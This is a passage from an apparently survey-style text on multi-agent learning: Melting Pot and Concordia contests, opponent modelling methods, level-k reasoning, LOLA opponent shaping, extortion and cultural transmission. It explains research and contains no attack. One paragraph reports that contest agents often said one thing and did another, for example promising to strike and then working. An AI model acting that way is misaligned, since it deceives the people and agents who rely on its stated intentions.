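Some studies, such as *CoDreamer*, use Melting Pot's games without its test scenarios. Its agents play Daycare, Cooperative Mining and two cooking games, and each player receives the sum of all players' rewards. Agents that communicated did better than similar agents that could not, but only with partners they had trained with.

Papers don't always make clear where the co-players come from. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including Stag Hunt and Clean Up. It describes training all the agents in a game, then selecting some as learners and using the rest as teammates with fixed policies. These teammates may be new to the learner, but they won't necessarily behave like the official bots. Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers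 who don't test generalisation can mistake agents' growing overfitting to each other for progress.

### The same design in text

The organisers' next contest, in 2024, used worlds described in text instead of grids. Language models create these worlds within a framework called Concordia. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) compares them to tabletop role-playing games. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes the action it will attempt, such as offering three coins for some fruit. Another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens and describes the result to the players.

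Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, carry over the distinction between substrate and background population. A substrate is now the rules of a social situation. There were five:

- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
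- In Haggling, merchants negotiate over the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

The organisers modelled the strategies of the background population on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. To test generalisation across co-players, they again used resident and visitor scenarios. To test generalisation across substrates, they changed the time and place of the story and the number of players. This is a fairly mild test, because the hidden scenarios were new versions of the same five situations.

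All the agents ran on one language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which Google released in 2024. Teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. Sharing one small model made the contest fair and affordable, but the results are weak evidence of what larger or later models can do.

### Where the language-model agents failed

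Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Their average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. In one scenario, the agents averaged nearly 0.9. Even a perfect agent might score below 1, because stubborn co-players may put the highest score out of reach, so 0.426 should not be read as a fraction of a perfect agent's score. It also can't be compared with scores from the Melting Pot contest, where 1 was the score of the best baseline.

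Smith and colleagues compared the entries with their own baseline, called the rational agent. Only five were significantly better, and most were about as good or significantly worse. They also labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities they expected it to require. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

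The ranking changed when the leading agents met each other. Smith and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess and translate into a probability that A beats B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

In the first stage, the agent MegaMind led with 1588 points and cgcal was fourth with 1564, so MegaMind would be expected to win 53% of their encounters. The top five and the baseline then played each other. Cgcal came first with 1561 points and MegaMind came last with 1433, below the baseline. On these ratings, cgcal would be expected to beat MegaMind 68% of the time. Three other ranking methods also put cgcal first, but placed MegaMind fourth of six. Some change in order is unsurprising because the first-stage gap was so small, but MegaMind's fall below the baseline suggests that its strategy worked better against the organisers' characters than against other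 strong agents. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground between the other agents and kept track of its own expected profit.

Several entries explicitly asked the language model to work out what others believed and wanted. One of them, fluffyagent, first built a model of the situation and the other agents, and came second in both stages. Another, super_agent, fell from third in the first stage to fourth in the second, and synthetic_tom, named after theory of mind, was tenth in the first stage. These agents differed in many other ways, so their rankings cannot show how much the theory-of-mind instructions helped. Two teams tried to make their agents recognise copies or likely allies, as the Melting Pot winner had. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline.

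Smith and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' records. Common failures included getting distracted from the task, making selfish decisions and losing track of goals. Contestants reported that agents often said one thing and did another. For example, an agent might promise to join a strike and then go to work, which would mislead co-players who predicted its behaviour from its words. Some contestants reported much higher scores in development than in the final, and the researchers acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting to the development scenarios.

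### Learning a partner or recognising a type

The two contests share a protocol, but they give agents very different starting points:

| | Melting Pot contest | Concordia contest |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is told | An image of its surroundings, with no explanation of the rules | A description in words, including its character's life history |
| Communication | Only through visible actions | Free conversation |
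| Practice in the game | Unlimited | Public versions of the same five situations |
| Earlier knowledge of such situations | None, unless the developers write it in | Whatever the language model learned from its training text |

Communication makes an agent's task easier and harder. A merchant can ask what price the other side would accept, while a Melting Pot agent has to infer another player's strategy from the tokens that player picks up. But the other merchant can lie, and an agent that can talk also has to persuade people.

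What an agent knew beforehand matters more for interpreting the scores. Gemma 2 was almost certainly trained on many accounts of haggling, strikes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. When a Concordia agent correctly predicts that a merchant will lower his price after a refusal, it may be relying on how merchants usually behave rather than on anything it has learned about this one. A Melting Pot agent trained from scratch has not learned from such accounts, but it may have encountered similar players in training.

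An experimenter could separate the two by giving some merchants an unusual habit, such as raising the price after every refusal. An agent that relies on what merchants usually do would keep refusing and waiting for a better offer. An agent that models this merchant would accept sooner, after seeing the price go up once or twice. Comparing an agent's behaviour with ordinary and unusual merchants, in the same story and with the same opening offers, would show how much it learns about a partner during the episode.

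## Acting on a model of another agent

An agent that has noticed a merchant's odd habit of raising his price still has to decide what to offer him. The watcher in the berry field faces the same kind of decision when it has two patches to choose from. The north patch will give it six berries if the walker goes south, but only one if the walker goes north too. The south patch is big enough to give it three either way. If the watcher thinks the walker will go south with probability $p$, it should go north when $6p + (1-p) > 3$, which means when $p$ is above 0.4. More generally, an agent with several candidate models $m$ of its co-player can choose

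$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_m P(m \mid h)\, Q(a, m),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $Q(a,m)$ is the return it expects from action $a$ if model $m$ is right. Better predictions do not always help. If $p$ rises from 60% to a well-founded 90%, the watcher goes north in both cases.

The formula also takes the walker's behaviour as given. It leaves out the possibility that the walker is trying to predict the watcher, or that the watcher's choice will change what the walker does later.

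### Policies that take in a summary

Most trained agents don't calculate this sum. Instead, one network compresses the co-player's behaviour into a vector $z$, much like ToMnet's character embedding, and the policy takes $z$ as an extra input. The policy learns how to use $z$ by training on reward.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the vector a definite meaning, the co-player's goal, and found a way to infer it without a second set of weights. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, the policy network $f$ takes in the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal. After each move by the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position and looks for the goal that would have made the move most likely. It leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the guess,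 usually in ten small steps:

$$\tilde z_{\text{other}} \leftarrow \tilde z_{\text{other}} + \alpha\, \nabla_{\tilde z_{\text{other}}} \log f(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}, z_{\text{self}}).$$

In one test, two players collect coins of three colours on a grid, with four coins of each colour. Each player has a goal colour that the other cannot see. The shared reward adds the squares of the numbers of coins collected in the two goal colours and subtracts the square of the number collected in the third. Collecting all eight coins in the goal colours earns $16 + 16 = 32$, while collecting all twelve coins earns only 16. Each player has ten moves, so it helps to pick up coins of whichever goal colour is closer, which requires knowing the partner's colour. Self Other-Modeling clearly outperformed an agent with no model of its partner. It also outperformed two agents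 that learned to predict their partner's next action but did not infer a goal.

The method assumes that the partner would act as the agent would. This is reasonable when both players have learned together in the same way, as they did here, but the agent could badly misread a new partner with different habits. The simulated partner also receives the agent's true goal, so the method cannot represent a partner that is wrong about that goal.

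Raileanu and colleagues' agents saw the whole grid, but Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), a 2021 method, is meant for agents that see only part of their environment. An encoder turns the agent's own observations and actions into a vector, and during training a decoder has to reconstruct the co-player's observations and actions from that vector. After training, the agent needs only the encoder.

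OPRE, the Melting Pot baseline that learns a set of responses, also trains on information that it lacks during play. Vezhnevets and colleagues compare this to an athlete watching a replay. One part of the network, $q(z \mid x')$, looks at what the other players saw, $x'$, and sorts it into a few situations $z$. Another part, $p(z \mid x_{\le t})$, has to predict the situation from the agent's own history. Only the second part is active during play, where the policy is

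$$\mu(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\le t})\, \eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z).$$

Here $\eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z)$ is an option, the agent's way of responding to situation $z$. Suppose the agent believes its opponent is collecting rock with probability 0.8 and scissors with probability 0.2. If the agent heads for a paper item with probability 0.9 under the option for rock and 0.1 under the option for scissors, its overall probability of heading for paper is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

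The situations have no labels, but the network also has to predict the agent's return from them, so $q$ learns to separate situations with different expected returns. Training then moves $p$ closer to $q$ by penalizing $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$.

This design is meant to separate mistakes in carrying out a strategy from mistakes in choosing one. An ordinary agent that collects rocks efficiently and then loses to paper learns to be worse at collecting rocks. OPRE can keep the skill and correct the decision to use it. In Vezhnevets and colleagues' experiments, it did significantly better than other methods against opponents it had not met in training. But the agent still has to recognize which response the situation calls for, and OPRE agents scored close to zero on the version of the game in Melting Pot 2.0.

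### When the partner is out of sight

When a partner moves out of view, the agent can no longer see what it is doing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* addresses this with a method called PIP, which gives the agent a second recurrent memory that only tracks the partner. This memory is trained to predict the partner's next few actions, its longer-term tendencies, and its location now and at several future steps. The location target blends the partner's true position with all the places it could have reached since the agent last saw it, so that the agent does not learn to be certain about a position it cannot know.

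The policy receives the contents of this memory and a measure of uncertainty about the partner's current location, $H/\log N$. $H$ is the entropy of the prediction over $N$ areas of the map, so the measure is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when every area is equally likely. The memory learns only from its prediction errors, so reward does not directly change it.

PIP played a cooking game called Burrito, in which each cook sees a 7 by 7 window, with 12 unfamiliar partners in each of four kitchens. It scored 249.0 in the open kitchen, against 165.5 for the best of six other methods, and 125.8 in a ring-shaped one, against 77.3 for the best alternative. In a kitchen where the cooks need each other, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was well within the margin of error. It also outscored two competing methods in a second cooking game and in Melting Pot's mining game.

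Part of the gain came from the training partners. PIP practises with partners produced by a generative model that learned from the combined views of two agents. With these partners but no predictions, it scored 181.6 in the open kitchen. Adding only predictions of behaviour raised the score to 211.0, adding only predictions of location raised it to 213.2, and adding both raised it to 249.0.

The researchers also checked whether the policy uses its model of the partner by setting the message from the second memory to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The Tartu studies lacked this kind of intervention. Removing the message hardly affected the agent's choice of action while the partner was in view. The effect grew after the partner disappeared and faded once the partner had been gone for a long time. The agent lost the most reward with the partners that spent the most time out of sight.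 If the change had only damaged the network, it should also have affected the agent's choices while the partner was visible.

Some designs use the model of the co-players to generate weights for the policy network. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, the agent searches a memory of past episodes for behaviour by teammates that led to high rewards and behaviour by opponents that led to low ones. A second network generates the weights from what the agent finds. Another component translates the other agents' observations into the learner's point of view, since players in different places see different things. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in StarCraft battles, Overcooked-AI and Melting Pot, though its Melting Pot tests may not have used the official bots.

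### Hypotheses in words

The vectors in these methods are hard to interpret, and the agent needs a lot of training to use them. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the vector with a sentence. Its agent uses a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, to describe the co-player's strategy from past encounters. In Running with Scissors, a description might be that the opponent always plays rock, or that it plays whatever beats the agent's last choice.

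For each description, the language model predicts what the opponent will play next. After the encounter, the agent compares the prediction with what happened and updates the description's value $V$:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V), \qquad r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ -1 & \text{if it was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A description counts as validated once its value reaches 0.7. If the value starts at zero, correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so validation takes four correct predictions in a row. A mistake then lowers the value to 0.23, and it takes three more correct predictions in a row to reach 0.7 again. In the long run, a description that is right a fraction $p$ of the time has an average value of $2p - 1$, so it has to be right about 85% of the time to average 0.7.

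The agent keeps testing up to five of its best earlier descriptions and includes them when it prompts the language model for a new one. It plans from the validated description with the highest value, or from the newest description if none has been validated. The language model turns the plan into subgoals, such as moving to a particular cell, and an ordinary pathfinding program carries them out.

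Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios from four games. They compared it with three other language-model agents, which had the same tools but did not test hypotheses about their co-players, and with two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning, PPO and OPRE. These are some of the average rewards:

| Co-player | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | PPO | OPRE |
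|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with Scissors: always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Running with Scissors: beats the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Kitchen: skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Kitchen: unhelpful partner | 426.8 | 398.1 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |

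Hypothetical Minds came first in all nine scenarios of two-player Running with Scissors, six of the eight scenarios of an eight-player version, and all three kitchen scenarios. Its lead in the kitchen scenarios was large with a skilled partner and small with one that did nothing useful, which fits the idea that it models its partner. In the two-player game, its rewards were near zero or negative until it had validated a description, and high afterwards.

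Cross and colleagues list among their contributions that their agent, Hypothetical Minds, beats all the alternatives in every game. In their own results, however, OPRE did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 48.8 over the ten scenarios to Hypothetical Minds' 40.8. They note that fixed rules do well in this game and that their agent wastes time walking across the map for tokens. The agent did do well with partners that defect at first and switch to tit-for-tat once punished. It defected until they switched and then cooperated.

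Hypothetical Minds scored 12.9, the highest of any agent, against the Running with Scissors bot that a player can trick with a feint. But Cross and colleagues report that the bot rarely saw what the agent was doing and often kept playing the same type, so the agent could win without deceiving it.

The comparison with trained agents is also uneven. PPO and OPRE had to learn the rules by playing (over a billion steps for OPRE), while Hypothetical Minds received the rules in its instructions, along with a text description of the map. The other language-model agents are a fairer comparison. One of them, PlanReAct, scored nearly as well as Hypothetical Minds against the bot that beats the agent's last choice, so planning ahead may account for much of the success there.

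Cross and colleagues tested which components of their agent mattered. The agent did better when it described the opponent and chose a strategy in separate requests to the language model than when it did both in one. Testing the descriptions against the opponent's behaviour improved the results further, and showing the language model its best earlier attempts helped most against the bot that beats the agent's last choice. GPT-4 could find the right description by reasoning alone, but not reliably. Weaker language models did considerably worse. Without the instructions to reason about the opponent's strategy, the agent still did well against adaptive opponents but struggled against fixed ones.

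An episode of 1,000 steps cost about 10 dollars and took 45 minutes. The agent made fewer requests once it had found a description that worked, so long searches were expensive and usually unsuccessful.

### What the other player expects

A bot that plays whatever beats its opponent's last choice is acting on a prediction that the opponent will repeat that choice. To beat the bot, a player has to anticipate this prediction. Level-$k$ reasoning is the simplest formal account of such nested predictions. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering anyone else. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that its opponent is level 1, and so on.

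Suppose the watcher and the walker are playing rock-paper-scissors and have both just played rock. If a level-0 player simply repeats its last choice, the walker's next move depends on its level:

| Walker's level | What it expects the watcher to play | What it plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | Rock |
| 1 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock |

The watcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the walker is level 0 and a 40% chance that it is level 1. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the watcher plays paper, it beats a level-0 walker and ties with a level-1 walker, for an expected payoff of 0.6. If it plays scissors, it loses to a level-0 walker and beats a level-1 walker, for an expected payoff of $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$. The watcher should therefore play paper, even though it can reason a step further. Scissors is better only when the watcher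 is more than two-thirds sure that the walker is level 1.

The walker then plays paper too. Suppose each type of walker follows its rule 80% of the time and makes each of the other two choices 10% of the time. These mistakes reduce the expected payoffs but don't change which choice is best. The probability that the walker is level 1 rises to $0.4 \times 0.8 / (0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1)$, or 84%. A level-1 walker will now expect the watcher to repeat paper and play scissors in response, so the watcher should play rock.

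Reasoning more deeply than the opponent is no better than reasoning less deeply. An agent needs to know the opponent's level, which it can't always infer from behaviour. For example, after playing rock twice, a level-3 walker plays rock again, as does a walker that doesn't model the watcher at all.

Level-$k$ reasoning says nothing about players who see different parts of the world. The interactive POMDP does. It is the framework, mentioned earlier, that distinguishes models with beliefs from models without them. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a single agent keeps a probability for every state the world might be in. In the interactive version, each possibility combines a state with a model of the other agent:

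$$IS_{i,\ell} = S \times M_{j,\ell-1}.$$

The set $S$ contains the states of the world, and $M_{j,\ell-1}$ contains the models of agent $j$ that agent $i$ considers when reasoning at level $\ell$. An intentional model contains $j$'s aims and $j$'s level-$(\ell-1)$ beliefs about the world and $i$. At the lowest level, an agent treats the other as part of the environment.

This framework can represent all four things on the earlier list: the walker's aims, beliefs, reactions and model of the watcher. However, it requires an enormous amount of computation. After every step, the watcher has to solve the walker's decision problem under each model to find out how likely the walker's behaviour was, then work out what the walker might have seen and update the walker's beliefs. With ten candidate models at each level, a level-2 watcher may have to solve 100 problems at the bottom of the hierarchy,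 and a level-3 watcher 1,000. The number of models also grows over time. If the walker could have seen any of ten things at each step, one model becomes ten after one step and a thousand after three.

Researchers therefore keep the recursion shallow or avoid it. Self Other-Modeling avoids it by assuming that the partner already knows the agent's goal. Hypothetical Minds can handle shallow recursion in words, because its language model can describe a level-1 strategy, such as "plays whatever beats my last choice", without having to derive it from nested beliefs.

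### Changing what the other agent learns

Besides responding to its co-player as it is, an agent can act to change it, as Hypothetical Minds did when it punished defectors until they began to cooperate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) built this idea into training in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In their method, LOLA, agents learn at the same time, and each accounts for its effect on the other's next update. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with introducing this approach, which researchers call opponent shaping.

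Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ the agents' expected returns. A naive learner changes its own parameters in the direction that most increases its return and treats the other agent as fixed. LOLA instead considers the return after the other agent's next naive step:

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1, \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

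The step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because what the second agent learns depends on how the first one plays. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives LOLA's update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much the first agent would gain from changes in the second agent's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how the first agent's policy changes the direction in which the second agent learns. The numbers $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes.

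In the earlier game, where one player earns $xy$ and the other $-xy$, naive learners add $\delta y$ to $x$ and subtract $\delta x$ from $y$. With $\delta = 0.1$, each step takes them about 0.5% further from the equilibrium at zero. LOLA's second term adds $-\delta\eta x$ to the first player's update and $-\delta\eta y$ to the second's, which pulls both $x$ and $y$ towards zero. With the same $\delta$ and $\eta = 1$, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 9% at every step. A player that expects its opponent to take advantage of a large $x$ has a reason to keep $x$ small.

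The main test was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 0 and the other earns −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Naive learners nearly always ended up defecting and earned an average of −1.98 a round. LOLA agents earned −1.06, and in most of the 50 runs they learned tit-for-tat.

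Tit-for-tat emerges because it teaches the other player to cooperate. If the first agent always defects, the second loses by cooperating more, so it learns to defect. If the first agent cooperates only after the second has cooperated, the second gains by cooperating and learns to do so. A naive learner ignores the benefit of influencing what its opponent learns because it treats the opponent's policy as fixed.

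Foerster and colleagues also tried second-order LOLA, which assumes that the opponent is itself a LOLA agent. These are average returns per round for the agent in the left column:

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whatever the opponent. Second-order LOLA, which adds another level of reasoning, scored −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA scored against itself. It also requires third derivatives, which are hard to estimate when agents learn from sampled games.

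### Does the agent have to know how the other learns?

A LOLA agent needs its opponent's parameters and assumes that the opponent learns by simple gradient steps of a known size. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by estimating the parameters from the opponent's behaviour. They tested this in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins, and when one agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

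The second requirement causes trouble even when two LOLA agents meet, since each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly traces LOLA's failures to agents that count on the opponent to give way. It restores a term that Foerster and colleagues had left out of their derivative, and finds it essential for stable learning. This term accounts for how $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ changes with $\theta^1$.

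Other researchers dropped the formula for the opponent's learning step. Instead, one agent trains over a long series of episodes while its co-player keeps learning, so the first agent can learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects what the co-player learns. These methods still require a division between naive learners, which update often, and slower "meta-learners" that observe them.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that neither a formula nor this division is necessary. Their agents are recurrent networks that can adapt to a co-player within an episode, through memory alone. To a co-player, such an agent is already a fast learner, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can discover how to influence it just by maximising reward.

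The game was again the Prisoner's Dilemma, played for 100 rounds. Both players earn 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. In half of its episodes, each learning agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a simple fixed agent with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing. The researchers used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard algorithm. The other, which they introduced, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds with this network and shifts its choice towards actions with higher estimated returns $\hat Q$:

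$$\pi(a \mid x_{\le t}) \propto p(a \mid x_{\le t})\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, \hat Q(x_{\le t}, a)\big).$$

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. But they ended up defecting when they played only other learning agents. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start of each episode what kind of co-player they had, apparently because they no longer had any reason to learn to adapt during play.

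### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain these results through extortion, a strategy in which one player makes cooperation worthwhile for the other but keeps most of the gains. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the watcher cooperates 70% of the time after the walker has cooperated and never after the walker has defected. Each time the walker cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an expected $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ in the next round. It therefore does best by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 0.4 a round, while the watcher earns $2 - 0.7 = 1.3$. Extortion works only if the walker adapts, so it fails against a walker that always defects.

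To test the explanation, the researchers first trained an agent only against the simple fixed agents. It learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within an episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward. With A2C, the new agent received about 1.25 a round, more than it would have received from mutual cooperation.

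Finally, the researchers let two extorters play each other and continue to learn. Each offered the other some reward for cooperating, so both began to cooperate more within the episode, and training then reinforced this change. In the full experiment, the fixed agents sustain this process because an agent has to stay adaptive to do well against them, which leaves it open to extortion by other learners.

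The final stage was less reliable with A2C. Two extorters trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection. The researchers suggest that the approach could scale to large pretrained models, which also adapt to recent input, but their experiments used only small networks in a two-player game with two possible actions.

An extorter also has to learn how its co-player's behaviour will respond to its own, but it can do this without representing what the co-player wants or expects. One way to test whether an extorter models expectations would be to pair it with two co-players that had behaved identically so far but had different reasons to expect cooperation in the next round. For instance, one might have seen the extorter betray a third player. An extorter that models expectations should treat the two differently from the first move,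 while one that has learned only how co-players respond would treat them the same until their behaviour diverged.

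## Training an agent to learn from an expert during an episode

The extorters in the last experiment watch a co-player to work out how to treat it. An agent can also watch another agent to learn about the world, as the watcher does when it infers from the walker's path that there are berries behind the hedge. A team at DeepMind trained an agent to do this in a three-dimensional simulation. The agent follows an expert along a route that earns reward and can keep to the route after the expert has gone. The researchers call this cultural transmission. They first described the agent in a 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, and published the final account in *Nature Communications* as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

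### Copying during training and copying during play

A common way to make a network imitate an expert is behavioural cloning. Researchers record what the expert does in many situations and train the network to do the same, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{expert}} \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t^{\text{expert}}$ is the action the expert took in it. All the copying happens while the weights $\theta$ are changing. If the recordings show a walker turning left at a fork to reach some berries, the trained network will turn left too. If the berries later move to the right-hand path, somebody has to record new demonstrations and train the network again.

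DeepMind's agent copies an expert after training, when its weights are fixed. It watches the expert take a route that is new to the agent and stores what it learns in its hidden state, which resets at the end of the episode. It can therefore follow an expert that goes left in one episode and right in the next. This is a form of meta-learning, because reinforcement learning has taught the network how to learn from an expert.

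The two methods also need different information. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Borsa, Munos and colleagues point out that cloning almost always requires demonstrations with the same kinds of observations and actions as the learner's. DeepMind's agent only sees another body moving and has to find its own movements that lead to the same result. Psychologists call the problem of finding these matching movements the correspondence problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues add that cloning and related methods are very effective on individual tasks but struggle with new ones. They give the example of a kitchen robot, which should be able to adapt on the spot when someone moves the spoons.

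### Agents that learned to follow

Borsa and colleagues had already shown that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to follow another. They put a learner and a teacher in a grid with two rooms and a goal in one of the eight corners. The teacher knew which corner held the goal and went there. The learner earned reward for reaching the goal but not for staying near the teacher. The teacher's presence helped a great deal when the learner could not see the goal, since alone it could do no better than visit the corners one after another. When the learner could see the goal, it eventually performed equally well with or without the teacher.

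In a harder version, the learner saw only the area around it, so it had to keep the teacher in view. It learned to look for the teacher, get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. After training in mazes of up to four rooms, it did the same in a maze of nine rooms without further learning. When the teacher was absent, the learner stayed in its starting room and waited for the teacher to appear, unless a goal was already in view.

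To make the learner independent, Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher with a probability that rose from 25% to 100% during training. The final agent could find goals alone in an environment it knew from many training episodes, but it had not learned to watch one demonstration and then repeat it.

*Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization* (Ndousse and colleagues, 2020) extended this work with GoalCycle, a grid game in which agents have to visit goals in the right order. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, these agents did better than agents that learned alone, both on hard exploration tasks and on tasks outside their training. An extra training loss for predicting the next step was crucial to this success. Like the earlier agents, the GoalCycle agents could not repeat a route within an episode after the expert had left, which is the main ability the DeepMind team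 wanted to add.

### A hidden order of goals

GoalCycle3D, the team's own environment, moves this game into three dimensions. Each world is a square between 16 and 37 metres wide, with bumpy ground and obstacles that players have to walk around or jump over. Between the obstacles are coloured spheres, the goals. At the start of an episode, the game picks a cyclic order for the spheres at random and does not reveal it. The reverse of that order is equally correct. The scoring rules are simple:

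- The first sphere a player enters earns 1 point, and so does each sphere that continues the order.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the player carries on as if this were its first sphere.
- Going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

With $n$ spheres, there are $(n-1)!$ cyclic orders, and two of them are correct. The chance of guessing a correct order is therefore

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!},$$

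which is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six. DeepMind's summary of the work (2022), published under the same title as the preprint, calls the order "impossible to guess". This is an exaggeration for four spheres, but guessing does not pay. Suppose a player in a five-sphere game always picks its next sphere at random from the other four. After its first sphere, or after a mistake, it is right half the time, because either neighbour in the cycle will do. Once it has a direction, only one of the four is right. In the long run it loses about 0.2 points per sphere.

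Visiting only some of the spheres is a poor strategy too. In one four-sphere game, a bot averaged 20.4 points by going round the full cycle, 8.6 by going round three spheres and 1.2 by going back and forth between two.

The agent senses the world through a 14 by 14 grid of rays spreading out in all directions. Each ray returns the type of object it hits and the distance to it, plus the colour if the object is a sphere. The agent also receives its own last reward. It can detect the expert's body but has no access to the expert's actions or observations.

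During training, the expert is a bot scripted to walk from sphere to sphere in the correct order. The bot doesn't respond to the agent, so the agent has little chance to learn how an expert might react to a follower or what an expert might expect of one. The expert and the agent also always have the same goal, since the same orders are correct for both.

### Why following pays

The agent is not directly rewarded for following or imitating the expert bot. But an agent that happens to follow the bot enters the spheres in the right order and collects points. If following is the most reliable way to earn points, the agent should learn to follow.

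Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that this cannot happen in every kind of world. Suppose an agent can observe everything relevant, including the correct order, and learns with a table that has a separate entry for each action in each state. Let $s$ be the state of the world apart from the expert, and let $e$ be what the expert is doing. If the expert affects neither the agent's rewards nor its movements, the value of an action $a$ is

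$$Q^*(s, e, a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') = Q^*(s, a).$$

The expert's behaviour no longer appears in the equation, so the agent gains nothing by taking it into account. Similarly, if the watcher could see every berry in the field, it would learn nothing new about their locations from the walker's path.

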